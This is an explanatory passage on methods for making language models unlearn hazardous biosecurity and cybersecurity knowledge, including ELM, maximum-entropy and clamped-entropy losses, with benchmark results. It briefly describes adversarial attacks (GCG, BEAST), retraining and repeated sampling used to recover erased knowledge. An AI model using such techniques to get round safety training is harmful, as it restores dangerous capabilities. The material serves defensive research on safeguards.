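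ELM suits subjects such as virology, which the earlier methods handle badly. The name changes in Who's Harry Potter depend on a text full of invented words, and IDK fine-tuning needs questions whose answers the model should forget. ELM needs ordinary text about the topic, text about other topics the model should remember, and a short description of the expertise to remove.

### Four criteria

Gandikota and colleagues judge an unlearning method by three criteria. Innocence means the model no longer has the knowledge, so no style of prompt brings it out and researchers can't find it in the model's activations. Seamlessness means the model still writes fluently about the erased topic. Specificity means the model's performance on everything else stays the same. They also test robustness, which is whether an attacker can recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts.

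Each criterion is easy to meet on its own. A model that answers every question about viruses with one repeated word reveals nothing about them, and an unmodified model is seamless and specific. Gandikota and colleagues argue that earlier methods each fail at least one of the three criteria. RMU produces obvious gibberish on hazardous prompts, while the Who's Harry Potter model writes well but can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

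The project page describes a seamless model as one that acts as if it had never heard of the concept, which is the same standard the retain model sets.

### Novice and expert prefixes

The method treats the original model as a classifier. Suppose that $x$ is a piece of text, $c_-$ is a prefix such as "You are an expert in bioweapons", and $c_+$ is the same prefix with "novice" in place of "expert". A reader who saw only $x$ could guess which prefix came before it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

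$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

Dividing the result for the novice by the result for the expert cancels $p(x)$:

$$\frac{p(c_+\mid x)}{p(c_-\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid c_+)}{p(x\mid c_-)}\cdot\frac{p(c_+)}{p(c_-)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts look more like a novice's. The other fraction contains only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text when each prefix is placed in front of it, so there is no need to train a separate classifier.

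ELM then multiplies the original probability of each text by this ratio, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the change. For a next token $v$ after the text $s$, the target is

$$p^{*}(v\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(v\mid s)\left(\frac{p(v\mid c_+,s)}{p(v\mid c_-,s)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and every $p$ on the right comes from the original model. The derivation is about whole texts, while the formula works one token at a time and rescales at each step, so the two agree only approximately. Gandikota and colleagues took the idea from classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow a caption more closely, and from earlier work on erasing concepts from such generators.

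This example illustrates the formula with invented numbers. The text is "Harry's two best friends are", and it has only three possible continuations. One of them, "two", might begin a vague phrase such as "two children from his school".

| Next token | Original | Novice | Expert | Novice ÷ expert | Original × ratio | Target ($\eta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
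| two | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 6.25 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

"Ron" drops from the most likely continuation to a distant third because an expert is much more likely to write it than a novice. The target makes "Ron" even less likely than it is for the novice, who would still write it 30% of the time. A vague phrase is now the most likely continuation, and a wrong name is the second most likely.

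ELM's formula is close to the one in Who's Harry Potter, but ELM gets the expert's predictions from a prefix instead of training a reinforced model. The formula also has no counterpart to the ReLU, so "Tom" rises in the table just because an expert is unlikely to write it.

The prefixes needn't be opposites. Gandikota and colleagues suggest "expert in biology" as another choice for $c_+$, which ought to move the model towards a biology teacher's prose and away from a beginner's. Whichever prefixes are used, the quality of the target depends on the model. If the model writes the same way after both prefixes, the ratio is one everywhere and the target matches the original model's distribution.

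### A strength of 500

In the main experiments, $\eta$ is 500, and lower values weakened the forgetting. In the example above, setting $\eta$ to 500 destroys the spread of probabilities that made the target look sensible.

| Strength $\eta$ | Ron | two | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"Tom" overtakes "two" when $\eta$ passes about 2.3, and at 500 it leads by a factor with more than a hundred digits. The target has then become a single label, the token with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability, and that token's original probability hardly matters. This is dangerous with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. If a fragment of computer code had an original probability of one in a billion here but a ratio of 11 instead of 10, it would beat "Tom" by a factor of about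 five trillion at a strength of 500.

There is a reasonable case for a large value, though. In a technical passage, the text already shows that an expert is writing, so a prefix may change the later predictions only slightly. Suppose the novice prefix makes "Ron" 1% less likely than the expert prefix does, and the other two tokens 1% more likely. At a strength of 1, the target would barely differ from the original. At 500, it gives "Ron" less than 0.0001, "two" 0.75 and "Tom" 0.25, which removes the fact and leaves the other tokens in their original proportions. This works only if the ratio of novice to expert probability is almost exactly the same for all the acceptable tokens, which is unlikely for a real model's small probabilities.

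A developer could avoid the worst labels by considering only tokens that are plausible under the original model, but the printed formula has no such limit. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that their change to the probabilities is sometimes too aggressive.

### The losses

Training uses three losses. The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the new model's predictions on text about the forgotten topic:

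$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{erase}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\Big[\sum_v p^{*}(v\mid s)\log p(v\mid s;\theta)\Big]$$

Like the other targeted losses, this one has a lower bound. At a strength of 500, it is nearly the same as ordinary training on one label per position.

The retain loss has the same form but uses the original model's predictions instead of $p^{*}$ and ordinary text instead of the forget set. It equals the retain-KL penalty up to a constant.

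The fluency loss is the unusual one. Its training text comes from the original model, which receives a passage on the forgotten topic as a prompt and writes a continuation. At each step it draws the next token from the target distribution, so the continuation moves away from expert text. The tokens it has already written then serve as an example of the desired kind of text for the tokens that follow. If $y$ is the continuation, the new model learns to predict it in the same way:

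$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fluency}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_v p^{*}(v\mid s,y_{<t})\log p(v\mid s,y_{<t};\theta)\Big]$$

The sum leaves out the prompt, since including it would train the model to write the hazardous passage.

Gandikota and colleagues insert a sentence after the prompt, and the original model continues from there. The sentence's several paraphrases all call the concept harmful and propose a more enjoyable topic. The researchers say that inserting it makes the model's behaviour consistent, and that a developer can choose a different sentence. According to their description, the loss covers only the tokens after the inserted sentence, but the trained models often produce versions of the sentence themselves. Perhaps the continuations repeat it often enough for the model to learn it.

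The inserted sentence fits poorly with the criterion of seamlessness. The appendix that introduces it describes the ideal as a model that never encountered the concept in training, but then describes a step that makes the model acknowledge the concept and suggest changing the topic. A novice would instead guess, ask, or get things wrong, and would have no reason to call a question about a virus dangerous. For smaller models, ELM therefore trains a response between a novice's answer and a refusal.

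The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses. Training used 5,000 biosecurity passages and 1,000 cybersecurity passages, each at most 700 characters long, from the forget texts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

### Small updates to early layers

ELM changes only a small part of the model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

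$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and the only trainable numbers are the roughly 33,000 they hold together.

On Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, Gandikota and colleagues applied the updates to layers 4 to 7. Earlier research had located much of a model's factual recall in its early and middle layers, and in their own search they also found that early layers worked best. The rank of the updates made no clear difference, so they kept it low.

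Restricting training to low-rank updates saves memory and protects the model's other abilities. Training the same layers of Zephyr without this restriction lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions further, to 25.4%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 45.2%. With the low-rank updates, MMLU accuracy was 56.6%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates a model's conversation out of 10, the model scored 3.4 without the restriction and 7.1 with it.

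### Results on hazardous knowledge

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and with representation noising (RepNoise), which combines gradient ascent with training that makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise. For R-PPL, they gave each model the WMDP questions without the answer options, let it write up to 500 tokens, and measured how improbable the text was under Llama 3.1 8B. The other columns show accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25.

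| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
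| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| | ELM without fluency loss | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |
| | ELM without fluency loss | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

The comparison on Zephyr is the most informative because it used the best RMU model that RMU's creators had released. ELM and RMU forgot equally well and lost little general knowledge, but ELM's text was much less surprising to the second model than RMU's. It was still a good deal more surprising than the original model's text.

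For the other models, Gandikota and colleagues had to tune the competing methods themselves, and had less success. RMU left Mistral-7B with 27.1% on MMLU, close to guessing. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept much of its hazardous knowledge after RMU, so its low R-PPL is little evidence of how fluently it would write after real forgetting. The table has no results from competing methods for the two large models, but it shows that Erasure of Language Memory also works on models much larger than seven or eight billion parameters. Both large models lost around 50 points on biosecurity and two or three on MMLU.

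Accuracy on the hazardous questions dropped suddenly about halfway through training, then declined slowly. Biosecurity knowledge took longer to forget than cybersecurity knowledge, possibly because the original model knew more about biosecurity.

The main robustness test was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that searches for a string of odd-looking tokens to add to a prompt so that the model begins its reply with words the attacker has chosen. With 20-token strings, the attack succeeded on the original models within 200 steps but failed on the ELM models even after more than 5,000. A typical reply under attack was a fluent but irrelevant profile of a Japanese band. BEAST, a faster attack of the same general kind, also failed. Retraining on the forget set, however, brought back some of the knowledge.

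### Removing one loss at a time

The next table shows what each loss contributes on Zephyr-7B. In the "random" rows, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the erase target with random numbers, replaced the fluency text with passages from Wikipedia, or did both.

| Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
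| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Without the fluency loss, the model forgets slightly more, but its text scores worse than RMU's on this measure. Without the erase loss, it produces very predictable text and retains all its biosecurity knowledge. So training a model only to continue hazardous prompts with harmless text doesn't remove the knowledge. Mekala and colleagues found much the same when they trained on alternative answers alone.

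The random target, which serves as a control, erased most of the cybersecurity knowledge but little of the biosecurity knowledge. This suggests that almost any disturbance would have erased the cybersecurity knowledge. The contrast between expert and novice must matter more for erasing biosecurity knowledge.

Training on Wikipedia passages gave nearly as good an R-PPL as training on ELM's own text, but the printed samples differ more. Asked about vaccine development, the model trained on Wikipedia passages responded with a refusal to discuss abortion. The version with both parts random has the lowest R-PPL of the versions that forgot anything, yet its answer was one nonsense word and a rising counter, which shows that repetitive text can score well on R-PPL.

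Varying the weights of the losses on Llama 3 8B gave similar results. Removing the fluency loss raised R-PPL from 7.9 to 22.3 and lowered biosecurity accuracy from 37% to 28%, so the fluency loss made the model forget somewhat less. Doubling the weight of the fluency loss also made the text less fluent, raising R-PPL to 11.6.

### Why smaller models need the fluency loss

The strength of 500 is a likely cause of the disfluent text. If it often makes the erase target a single odd token, a model that learns the target well will write odd tokens, and something else has to restore fluency. It is surprising that the fluency loss is used for this, however, because its target comes from the same formula as the erase target.

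The erase loss trains the model on what should follow passages that experts wrote. When the model answers a question, however, it soon has to continue its own words. If the first token it generates is odd, it is in a context that neither the erase loss nor the retain loss covers, and one odd token then leads to another. The fluency loss covers these contexts because it trains the model on long continuations, and the inserted sentence gives each continuation an ordinary English beginning. This would also explain why removing the fluency loss ruins the text but does not harm multiple-choice scores, which require only one token.

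Results from the large models suggest that the strength alone is not to blame. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3 70B had R-PPL scores of 5.1 and 4.3 without the fluency loss. If their targets were as extreme as Zephyr's, the same collapse to single labels did little damage to these models. Larger models may assign more sensible ratios to rare tokens, so that the winning label is an acceptable word. Or the updates may disturb them less, because updating four layers changes an eighth of Zephyr's 32 layers but only a twentieth of Llama 3 70B's 80. Testing a range of strengths without the fluency loss, on a small and a large model, would help separate these explanations.

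### What ELM models write

Gandikota and colleagues list as a limitation that the generated text is basically fluent but sometimes lacks semantic coherence. Their own samples suggest that this happens more often than "sometimes" implies. Asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus and its role in cancer, the original model described how the protein makes cells multiply. The ELM model's answer proposed something more fun, moved on to computer viruses, mentioned what "the novice writer" might know, and ended with anticipation of the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. The word "novice" presumably got into the training text from the prefix.

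Other answers are just as far off topic. A question about a pathogen that causes abscesses produced a monologue in which a person with herpes compares twelve-step programmes. A question about a method in genetics produced a page of motivational quotations, each with a doubtful attribution. The sentences are mostly grammatical, and a second language model may assign them high probability, but they don't answer the question. Anyone who read two or three of these answers would know that something had happened to the model.

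A few passages do resemble a novice's writing. The full ELM model answered the vaccine question, which mentioned alphaviruses, with "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant," a good imitation of someone reasoning from the name alone. The answer then dropped the subject because it sounded too dangerous. Asked how to list the options in a module of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, the model first changed the subject from "this hazardous topic" and then presented itself as an aspiring coder with no working code to show. In both answers, imitating a novice and changing the topic interfere with each other.

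The model still responds normally to unrelated prompts. Its advice on teaching a biology class is almost the same as the original model's, and its chocolate cake recipe includes a cup of chocolate chips that the original's doesn't. It names the two moons of Mars correctly but gives two incompatible distances for Phobos.

### Tests by other researchers

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result for seamlessness in *CRISP*. Their method, also called CRISP, trains a model to suppress features that respond to hazardous text. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into more interpretable features. For comparison, they ran ELM and RMU on two models, trying 200 settings of each method. They gave every model 100 harmless sentence openings per subject, on topics such as antiviral drugs and antivirus software, and had Claude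 Sonnet 4 rate the fluency of the next 50 tokens from 0 to 2.

| Model and subject | Original | RMU | ELM | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biosecurity | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biosecurity | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

ELM's text is more fluent than RMU's on cybersecurity but much less fluent on biosecurity. ELM also forgot less about biosecurity on Llama, where it answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% for RMU. In one sample, the opening stated that viruses need host cells to replicate. The ELM model continued with "blah blah blah", declined to discuss the topic, and offered to discuss "[insert random topic here]" instead. Given an opening about carcinogens, the smaller ELM model wrote a long string of formatting tags.

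Several features of the test may have hurt ELM. Ashuach and colleagues chose the settings based on forgetting, retained knowledge of the field and MMLU scores, not fluency. The models always picked the most likely token, which encourages repetition. The smaller ELM model had also lost more than ten points on MMLU after biosecurity training, so its poor prose may reflect general damage. But RMU was tested under the same conditions. The prompts were also a fairer test of writing like a novice than WMDP's questions are, since a novice can finish a sentence about antiviral drugs.

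The Llama settings also offer some evidence on the role of $\eta$. The fluent cybersecurity model used a strength of 10,000 and the incoherent biosecurity model used 800, so a higher strength evidently doesn't always make the text worse. The target may already be close to a single label at 800, which could leave little for a higher value to change. The incoherent model also had twice the weight on the erase loss and more than twice the learning rate, and these differences might matter more. The subjects differ as well, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

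Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested ELM on eleven narrower concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. They used one Wikipedia article per concept as the forget set and asked open-ended questions that required written answers. ELM reduced accuracy on the erased concept to 15% of its original level on Gemma 2 2B and to 21% on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU reduced it to 22% and 8%, so neither method was consistently better at forgetting. With ELM, coherence stayed at 98% or more of its original score on general tasks, such as listing ways to stay healthy. This rules out widespread damage to the models' writing, but the tasks didn't test how coherently the models write about an erased concept.

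*RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), including Gandikota, tests how far the forgetting reaches. They generated about 353,000 questions from Wikipedia articles that varied in similarity to the topics in WMDP's biosecurity questions, and tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on them. The ELM model did worst on questions close to the erased topics and recovered smoothly as the questions became less related, whereas two of the other methods caused steep losses at every distance.

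All eight methods scored much lower on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves the underlying concepts in place. ELM's results have another possible explanation. WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while a Wikipedia article contains much that an interested amateur would know, so a model that had truly become a novice should also fail more of the WMDP questions. Testing with Wikipedia questions of graded difficulty on the same topics could distinguish the two explanations.

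## Raising uncertainty on the forgotten topic and protecting all other text

ELM needs a description of how a novice writes. A simpler proposal doesn't specify what the model should write about the forgotten topic. The developer makes the model uncertain about every next token when the topic comes up and preserves its predictions on all other text. Nobody has to write refusals or false answers, and a model that gives every token the same probability can't confidently state something false about a real person.

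Yuan and colleagues proposed this because, they argue, nobody can predict how a retain model would answer. They chose instead to imitate an untrained model with random weights, whose behaviour is known in advance. Such a model has never seen the forget set and gives every possible next token roughly the same probability.

### The maximum-entropy loss

Let $P_t$ be the model's probabilities for the token at position $t$ of a forget-set text with $T$ tokens. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$. The maximum-entropy (ME) loss is the average KL divergence between the two:

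$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ME}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)\right]$$

At a single position, writing out the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{1/K}=\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)+\log K=\log K-H(P)$$

where $H(P)=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$ is the entropy. The $\log K$ comes out of the sum because the probabilities add up to one. It is a constant, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the entropy.

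The next table shows some values for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, when all tokens other than the true one share the remaining probability equally. The last column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Probability of the true token | Entropy | ME loss | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 10.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.88 | 4.49 | 358 |
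| 0.1 | 9.66 | 0.71 | 15,700 |
| 1/32,000 | 10.37 | 0 | 32,000 |

The loss can't fall below zero, so it has a stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks. It also specifies the whole distribution. Gradient ascent can replace "Ron" with "Hermione", but this loss rises if either name has a high probability.

Most methods apply the forget loss only to the answers. Yuan and colleagues also apply theirs to the questions, and found that performance on the retain set was less stable when they didn't.

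### Why full entropy produces random tokens

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens includes pieces of words from many languages, single letters and fragments of code. At full entropy, each token has a probability of about 0.003%. If 1,000 of them would fit at a given point in an answer, which is a generous estimate, the chance of drawing one is 1 in 32, and the chance of drawing ten suitable tokens in a row is about one in a million billion.

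Other ways of choosing tokens don't help. Lowering the temperature favours the more likely tokens by magnifying existing differences in probability, but a uniform distribution has none. In practice the probabilities are never exactly equal, so a model that always picks the most likely token follows whatever tiny differences remain and may pick the same token every time.

The printed answers fit this description. When Yuan and colleagues asked for book titles by Takashi Nakamura, a Llama 2 with random weights repeated "depois" (Portuguese for "afterwards"), and the model trained with the ME loss repeated a single Cyrillic letter.

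Another example tracks the model's answers to one question during training on the 10% TOFU task. After the first epoch, the model still gave the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents word for word. After the second, its answer mixed fragments of the question with pieces of code and "asdfghjkl", the middle row of a keyboard. Later answers were similar, with more Cyrillic.

### Results on TOFU

The TOFU results are the best evidence for the method. The table uses the same measures as the comparison of refusal methods, with utility first and forget efficacy second.

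| Objective | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| ME + retain training | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| ME + retain-KL | 0.51 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.97 |

With ordinary retain training, the ME loss matches or nearly matches the utility of IDK fine-tuning with the answer preservation loss, and it causes more forgetting. The difference in forgetting comes mainly from the probability of the true answers. The average token of a true answer still has a probability of about 0.7 after IDK fine-tuning, compared with 0.004 to 0.016 after training with the ME loss. The ME model would therefore be unlikely to complete a true answer if it were given the first few words.

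The ME model's utility also stayed high through the nine successive removals that reduced the refusal-trained model's utility to near zero. When Yuan and colleagues tested unlearning of facts about real people, the ME loss did best of the untargeted methods.

On the 1% task, though, the ME model's answers to retain questions had a factual consistency of only 0.63, compared with 0.92 for refusal training. On the 10% task, the ME model scored higher, 0.78 to 0.63. Training on the 1% task's 40 forget-set questions takes only a few updates, so the retain term may not have had time to repair the early damage.

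None of these scores penalises nonsense on the forgotten topic. Yuan and colleagues measure how varied an answer's tokens are, but they leave this measure out of forget efficacy because an untargeted method may produce random text.

TOFU's forget quality is also a poor guide here. In the run about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, it rose from 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ after the first epoch to 0.29 after the second, well above the threshold for success, and fell back to 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ after the third. It peaked because the model's uncertainty reached the retain model's level before rising much higher. The model's answer was gibberish at the peak and afterwards.

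### Flattening the logits

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, also aim for a uniform distribution, but they replace the entropy loss. They object that its gradient fades as the distribution becomes flat, which slows the last part of training. Their logit-margin loss works on the logits $z_v$ directly:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{margin}}=\Big(\max_v z_v-\frac{1}{K}\sum_v z_v\Big)^2$$

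The loss is an average over the tokens of each forget-set answer. It is zero only when the largest logit equals the mean logit, so all the logits are equal and the distribution is uniform.

The paper describes the margin loss's gradient as non-vanishing near uniformity. It does fall to zero at uniformity, since the slope of a square is zero at zero, but it stays useful much closer to that point than the ME loss's gradient does. The ME loss's gradient with respect to a logit $z_v$ is $p_v(\log p_v+H)$. If one logit exceeds all the others by a small amount $\delta$, this is about $\delta/K$, where $K$ is the vocabulary size, while the margin loss's gradient is about $2\delta$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the margin loss's gradient is about 64,000 times as large.

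The margin also limits how likely the top token can be. Entesari and colleagues prove that if the largest logit exceeds the mean by at most $\delta$, then

$$\max_v p_v\le\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\delta K/(K-1)}}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 10 allows the most likely token a probability of up to 41%. A margin of 5 limits it to about 0.5%, and a margin of 1 to less than 0.01%. A developer can therefore calculate from the loss how confident the model could still be.

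To protect other text, they set a limit on the retain loss instead of a fixed weight. Training minimises the forget loss subject to $\mathcal{L}_r\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the original model's retain loss. In practice, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. After an initial period with $\lambda$ fixed, each step raises $\lambda$ if the retain loss is over the limit and lowers it, to zero at the least, if the retain loss is under. Optimisation theory calls the model's parameters the primal variables and $\lambda$ the dual variable, so this is a primal-dual method. Entesari and colleagues argue that the retain loss is already low at the start, so training only needs to keep it there.

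On TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.1 8B, their method raised model utility from 0.63 to 0.73. It also scored 0.96 out of 1 for forgetting, the best of the methods they compared. The one weak result was fluency, which a judge model rated 7.7 out of 10. The uniform target is a more likely cause than successful forgetting, their first explanation, because the retain model also has none of the forgotten knowledge and scored 9.8 for fluency. In their conclusion, they allow that the uniform target may be the cause.

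### Uncertainty at a few tokens

A forget-set answer such as "The author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" begins with four or five words that reveal nothing. The ME loss flattens the model's predictions for those words too. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, restrict the flattening to the places where the secret begins. In their method, PALU, a language model such as GPT-4 marks the sensitive parts of each answer, and PALU then treats the tokens of the answer in three ways:

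- At the first three tokens of each sensitive part, here the beginning of "Basil", training flattens the distribution.
- At ordinary words such as "The author's name is", a KL penalty keeps the predictions close to the original model's.
- The rest of the sensitive part gets no training, because a model that never starts the name is unlikely to finish it.

PALU also flattens only part of the vocabulary. If $S$ is the set of the 5,000 tokens that the original model considers likeliest at a position, the loss there is

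$$\ell_{\mathrm{local}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}(z_v-c)^2$$

This pulls the 5,000 logits towards a common value $c$. Zhai and colleagues tried four choices of $c$ and found that the one corresponding to a fully uniform distribution was too strict. The best choice was the average of all the model's current logits, which lowers the sensitive tokens' logits to the background level.

They also varied the size of $S$ and saw almost no further benefit beyond 5,000 tokens. With a single token, model utility fell to about 0.0001. They attribute this to probability moving to synonyms of the suppressed token, but that would explain poor forgetting better than lost utility.

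On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, PALU had a forget quality of 0.71, and its utility was almost equal to the retain model's. Its fluency score was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the primal-dual method and 0.89 for the retain model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods' fluency scores were much closer, at 0.87 for PALU and 0.81 for the primal-dual method.

PALU's fluency probably depends on training stopping well short of its target. If the 5,000 logits were equal, the first token of each name would be nearly random. The distribution would also be much flatter than the retain model's, and forget quality would be poor, as it was for the ME loss.

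### Stopping once a token is uncertain enough

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the opposite objection to the one that led to the margin loss. They don't mind that the entropy gradient becomes small near uniformity. They mind that it never reaches zero, because every further push on an already forgotten token may disturb parameters that other text needs. Their clamped-entropy loss for a position is

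$$\ell_{\mathrm{clamp}}=\max\big(0,\;\tau\log K-H(P)\big)$$

with $\tau=0.7$. Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss is zero and so is its gradient. The remaining forget-set tokens continue to train until they cross the same threshold.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold is an entropy of 7.26, equivalent to about 1,400 equally likely tokens. That is far too many for readable text. The original models in the ELM experiments wrote text with an R-PPL of about 3 to 6, meaning a second model was about as uncertain as if it had three to six equally likely tokens to choose from. The clamp therefore protects the rest of the model but does little to make answers about the forgotten topic readable.

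In theory, a distribution can also reach the entropy threshold while the true token keeps a probability of 36%, provided that the other 64% is spread evenly over the vocabulary. The true token would then still be the most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token would give the old answer. The logit margin would reveal this problem, but entropy alone would not. The problem doesn't seem to have arisen in the experiments. On TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, the average probability of the forget-set answers was at most 0.015 after training.

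BLADE combines this loss with strong protection for other text. Before each forgetting step, it trains the model for three ordinary steps on the retain set to repair damage from the previous forgetting step. The forgetting step includes a multiplier $\lambda$ like the one in the primal-dual method, except that it rises ten times as fast as it falls. BLADE changes the model only through low-rank updates, as in ELM.

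Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested the parts separately on MUSE, a benchmark whose forget sets are Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. The table shows results for the books, and each row comes from a single run. The overall score is a harmonic mean that also includes word-for-word memorisation.

| Forget loss | Forgotten knowledge still present | Retained knowledge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
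| Clamped entropy | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Logit margin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clamp slightly improves both forgetting and retention. Removing it may cause more violations of the retain limit, which would raise $\lambda$ and reduce how much the model can forget.

It is surprising that the logit margin fails here, since the same loss works well in the method Entesari and colleagues designed it for. Evidently, a forget loss that works with one kind of protection may not work with another. One possible reason is that BLADE's settings suit the smaller values of the clamped loss, which never exceeds about 7.3, whereas a margin of 20 gives a loss of 400.

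Clamping may matter more when a developer has to unlearn repeatedly. Over four successive rounds on the news articles, BLADE's overall score stayed above 0.52, while the primal-dual method's score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 by the second round. Like the evaluation for the ME loss, BLADE's doesn't penalize nonsense on the forgotten topic, because the judge model rates the quality of answers only for retain questions and rates answers to forget-set questions only for how much they leak.

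### Lowering entropy on the forgotten topic

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) also add an entropy term, but with the opposite sign, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They note that most tests of unlearning check one answer per question, generated by always picking the most likely token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so the same question can get different answers. If 5% of a model's samples contain the correct answer, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it.

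The released Who's Harry Potter model leaked nothing on the test questions when it chose the likeliest token at every step. When its answers were sampled repeatedly, some were correct, and for 38% of the questions the samples could not rule out a leak rate above 10%.

Their remedy is to make the model's answers about the forgotten topic less varied. To an existing unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}$, such as NPO's, they add two entropy terms:

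$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}(\theta)+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[H]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[H]$$

Here $H$ is the average entropy over the tokens of a text. The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, so training lowers the entropy on the forget set. The weight $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative, which keeps answers to other questions varied.

After this training, the model is unusually confident on forget-set questions. Scholten and colleagues therefore set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in an answer is above a threshold, so that the model gives the same answer every time.

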